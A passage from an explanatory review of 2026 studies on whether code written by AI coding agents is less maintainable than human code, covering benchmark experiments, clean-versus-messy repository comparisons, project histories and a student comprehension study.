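The researchers also checked whether properties of the agents' earlier changes, such as size and complexity, predicted later results. None of these properties predicted the cases where starting from the agent's code turned a success into a failure, but there were only 36 such cases. Simpler code was associated with the opposite result, where only the attempt that started from the agent's code succeeded. This is weak evidence that structure matters, because the researchers tested 24 associations and would expect about one to look significant by chance.

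### New code inside old functions

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a method called CodeThread, which takes a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and deletes the code inside the functions that the task concerns, leaving their names and arguments. An agent rewrites the functions, and the researchers keep its version only if it passes the existing tests and doesn't already solve the original task. The agent then attempts that task twice, once with the developers' functions and once with the rewritten ones.

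They tested four models on four benchmarks. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model built on agent-written functions:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
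| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The FeatBench results cover only 16 tasks, so a single task changes the score by about six points. Over all 406 tasks that the models have in common, the average drop was about 5.5 points, and it was larger for refactoring (8.2 points) than for bug fixes (4.1). Across the full results, only one of the two attempts succeeded in 454 cases, and in 64% of those it was the attempt on human code. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been about even.

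Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the two kinds of case. Differences in the complexity and length of the first-step code didn't predict which attempt would succeed. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors. In the reporting program, such a change might look like this:

```python
fmt = report.fmt                     # developers
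fmt = getattr(report, "fmt", None)   # agent
```

If a report has no format, the first line stops with an error and the second continues. The existing tests may not include such a report, so both versions pass, but a later feature might rely on the error. The odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high with changes of this sort. These changes alter what the program does, so this result matches SWE-Maintain's finding that wrong behaviour is a bigger problem than bad structure.

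Most of the drop remains unexplained, however. When Patel and colleagues had a model judge examine failed attempts, it attributed only about a fifth to the changed handling of input and errors and identified no cause for about three quarters. Their estimates for the usual measures are also imprecise. For one measure of complexity, the data are compatible with anything from nearly halving the odds to raising them by about 60%.

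Memorization could explain part of the drop. The tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the developers' functions in training along with the real fix, which would fit those functions better than the rewritten ones. SWE-Maintain acknowledges that developers' code may have the same advantage in its benchmark.

CodeThread also keeps the functions' names and arguments, so the agent never decides how to divide the program. In the reporting program, the agent could rewrite the body of `render` but couldn't replace the subclasses with separate parts.

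### Clean and messy twins

The most direct way to measure the effect of structure is to change the structure and nothing else. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) does this with six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in cleanliness. For three pairs, agents made a clean repository messy by copying logic, merging helper functions into their callers and adding unused code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

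The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. Scores this high left little room for structure to make a difference. On clean code the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned to files it had already edited 34% less often, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as less uncertainty about its edits.

The savings varied widely between tasks. Excluding six control tasks that cleanliness shouldn't affect, the agent read fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 tasks and more in 11. If each task were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur over 40% of the time. Much of the overall saving came from tasks that involved several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on the clean version.

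The pairs also differed less in structure than the labels "clean" and "messy" suggest. In the three that agents had cleaned up, complexity per thousand lines was only 5% to 9% lower in the clean version. The contrast was greatest in a private codebase, `sonarcloud-codedatalake`, whose messy version was more than six times as complex as the clean one. There the agent read 29% fewer tokens when working on the clean version. One codebase can't establish a pattern, but this result suggests that a large difference in structure may affect agents' token use more than the average implies.

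How someone cleans up code also affects how much an agent reads. In a library for Java bytecode, the messy version handled every instruction in two functions of several hundred lines each. The clean version split them into named helpers that the agent could find with a text search, and on one task the agent read 35% fewer tokens. In another repository, the clean-up added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

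Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose checker they used to define clean code. CodeScene has a similar interest in the results of Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, one of whom works there. They had three models review and fix 465 pull requests written by agents. Each extra point on CodeScene's ten-point code health scale was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% lower token use, which implies about 22% to 35% lower use for the median healthy pull request than for the median unhealthy one. The association disappeared when they controlled for file size, so the models may have used more tokens on unhealthy code because the files were longer. Splitting a file sensibly would reduce token use, but raising the score without making files smaller might not.

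Poor structure affects success more clearly in weaker models. For *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests. Gemma 3 27B broke 44% of the healthy programs and 59% of the unhealthy ones, and four other models of similar size also did significantly worse on unhealthy code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16%, and Claude Code broke 4% and 5%. Neither Claude difference was statistically significant, though the study tested those systems on only 1,000 programs.

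This fits the prediction that better agents will cope with messy code more easily. But the healthy and unhealthy programs weren't versions of the same program. The unhealthy ones may solve harder problems, and a model has more to change in them and so more chances to break something.

### Fifty projects over five years

If agents were seriously damaging the structure of real software, it might show up in projects that use them. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 Java and 25 Python projects in 2021, before ChatGPT; in 2024, when developers may have been using language models; and in 2026, when all 50 showed traces of coding agents. Quality was largely stable. Complexity, bugs and security warnings did not change significantly, and the number of code smells per function was 7.34% lower in 2026 than in 2021.

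Code smells probably fell by more than 7.34%. Marchezan and colleagues analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of smells per function, so the 7.34% seems to describe the fall in one plus that number. The median fell from 0.45 to 0.38 smells per function in Java and from 0.30 to 0.20 in Python.

None of this shows that agents improved the code, because all 50 projects had adopted agents and there was no comparison with similar projects that hadn't. Refactoring, new contributors or better checking tools could have produced the same change over the five years. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who did have a comparison group, found that complexity rose after projects adopted agents.

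New code could also be worse without changing the averages much. Marchezan and colleagues identified about 90,000 functions as new between 2024 and 2026, compared with roughly a million functions in the 2021 versions. Even if every new function had twice as many smells as an old one, the average for a whole project would rise by less than a tenth. People also wrote some of the new functions, and the data don't show how many.

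The sample also favours well-run projects. Each had at least 1,000 commits, several contributors and automatic checks, so experienced people were probably reviewing what the agents wrote. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five agents in real projects and finds that several measures of quality and maintenance vary more between agents than between agents and people. Above all, counting code smells before and after a change doesn't measure whether the next change became easier.

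### Correctness first, or too short a test

One explanation for these results is that structure matters much less to agents than correctness does. When SWE-Maintain's agents inherited code that passed its tests, their disadvantage mostly disappeared, and Trivedi and Schmitt's agent succeeded as often on messy code as on clean code. If so, a team with limited time would do better to rerun old tests after every change than to debate class hierarchies.

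The other explanation is that the experiments were too short and the measures too crude to detect the harm bad design does. SWE-Maintain has three steps and CodeThread two, while a real program may go through hundreds of changes. Several of the measures also rate the reporting program's single `run` method at least as highly as the seven parts, so they could fail to predict trouble even if design mattered a great deal. SlopCodeBench is longer, but its erosion score has the same weakness.

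For small changes to existing code, the evidence favours the first explanation. Bad design has little chance to do harm in a 17-line bug fix, and agents can evidently work around a lot of messy code. For larger changes the question is open, because none of these experiments had agents extend two different designs of the same program.

The reporting program would make a suitable test. Researchers could give agents each version, the one with 12 subclasses and the one with seven parts, and ask them to add a fifth format, a new way of sending email and encryption for every report. They would then check every combination of format and destination and count the places the agent had to edit. If the agent missed one of the four copies of the email code, poor structure would have caused incorrect behaviour, so the two explanations partly overlap.

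### Code that people still have to understand

Even if agents can maintain badly organised code, people may still have to explain it, approve changes to it or repair it when an agent can't. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will let people update software without knowing its internals. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that in a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it.

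*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. Fifty-four computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and added features to it without the agent.

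Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions. They were slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started with more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the chatbot group was better at adding features. That result is hard to interpret, because a student who wrote an accurate program with only the chatbot's help was probably a stronger programmer than one who got it from the agent. The researchers also adjusted for scores on a short skills quiz, but this can only partly correct for this difference in skill.

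The students were new to the small program and would never need it again, so the results may not apply to professionals who work on the same system for years. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which people extended code that others had written with or without AI help. The resulting code was of similar quality either way. Whether people wrote the original code themselves may therefore matter more than whether AI helped write it.

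Structure may still affect how well people understand the code. Among the students who used the agent, those who received simpler code understood it better. Balepur and colleagues suggest using readability measures when training agents, although they didn't test whether the same student would understand simpler code better.
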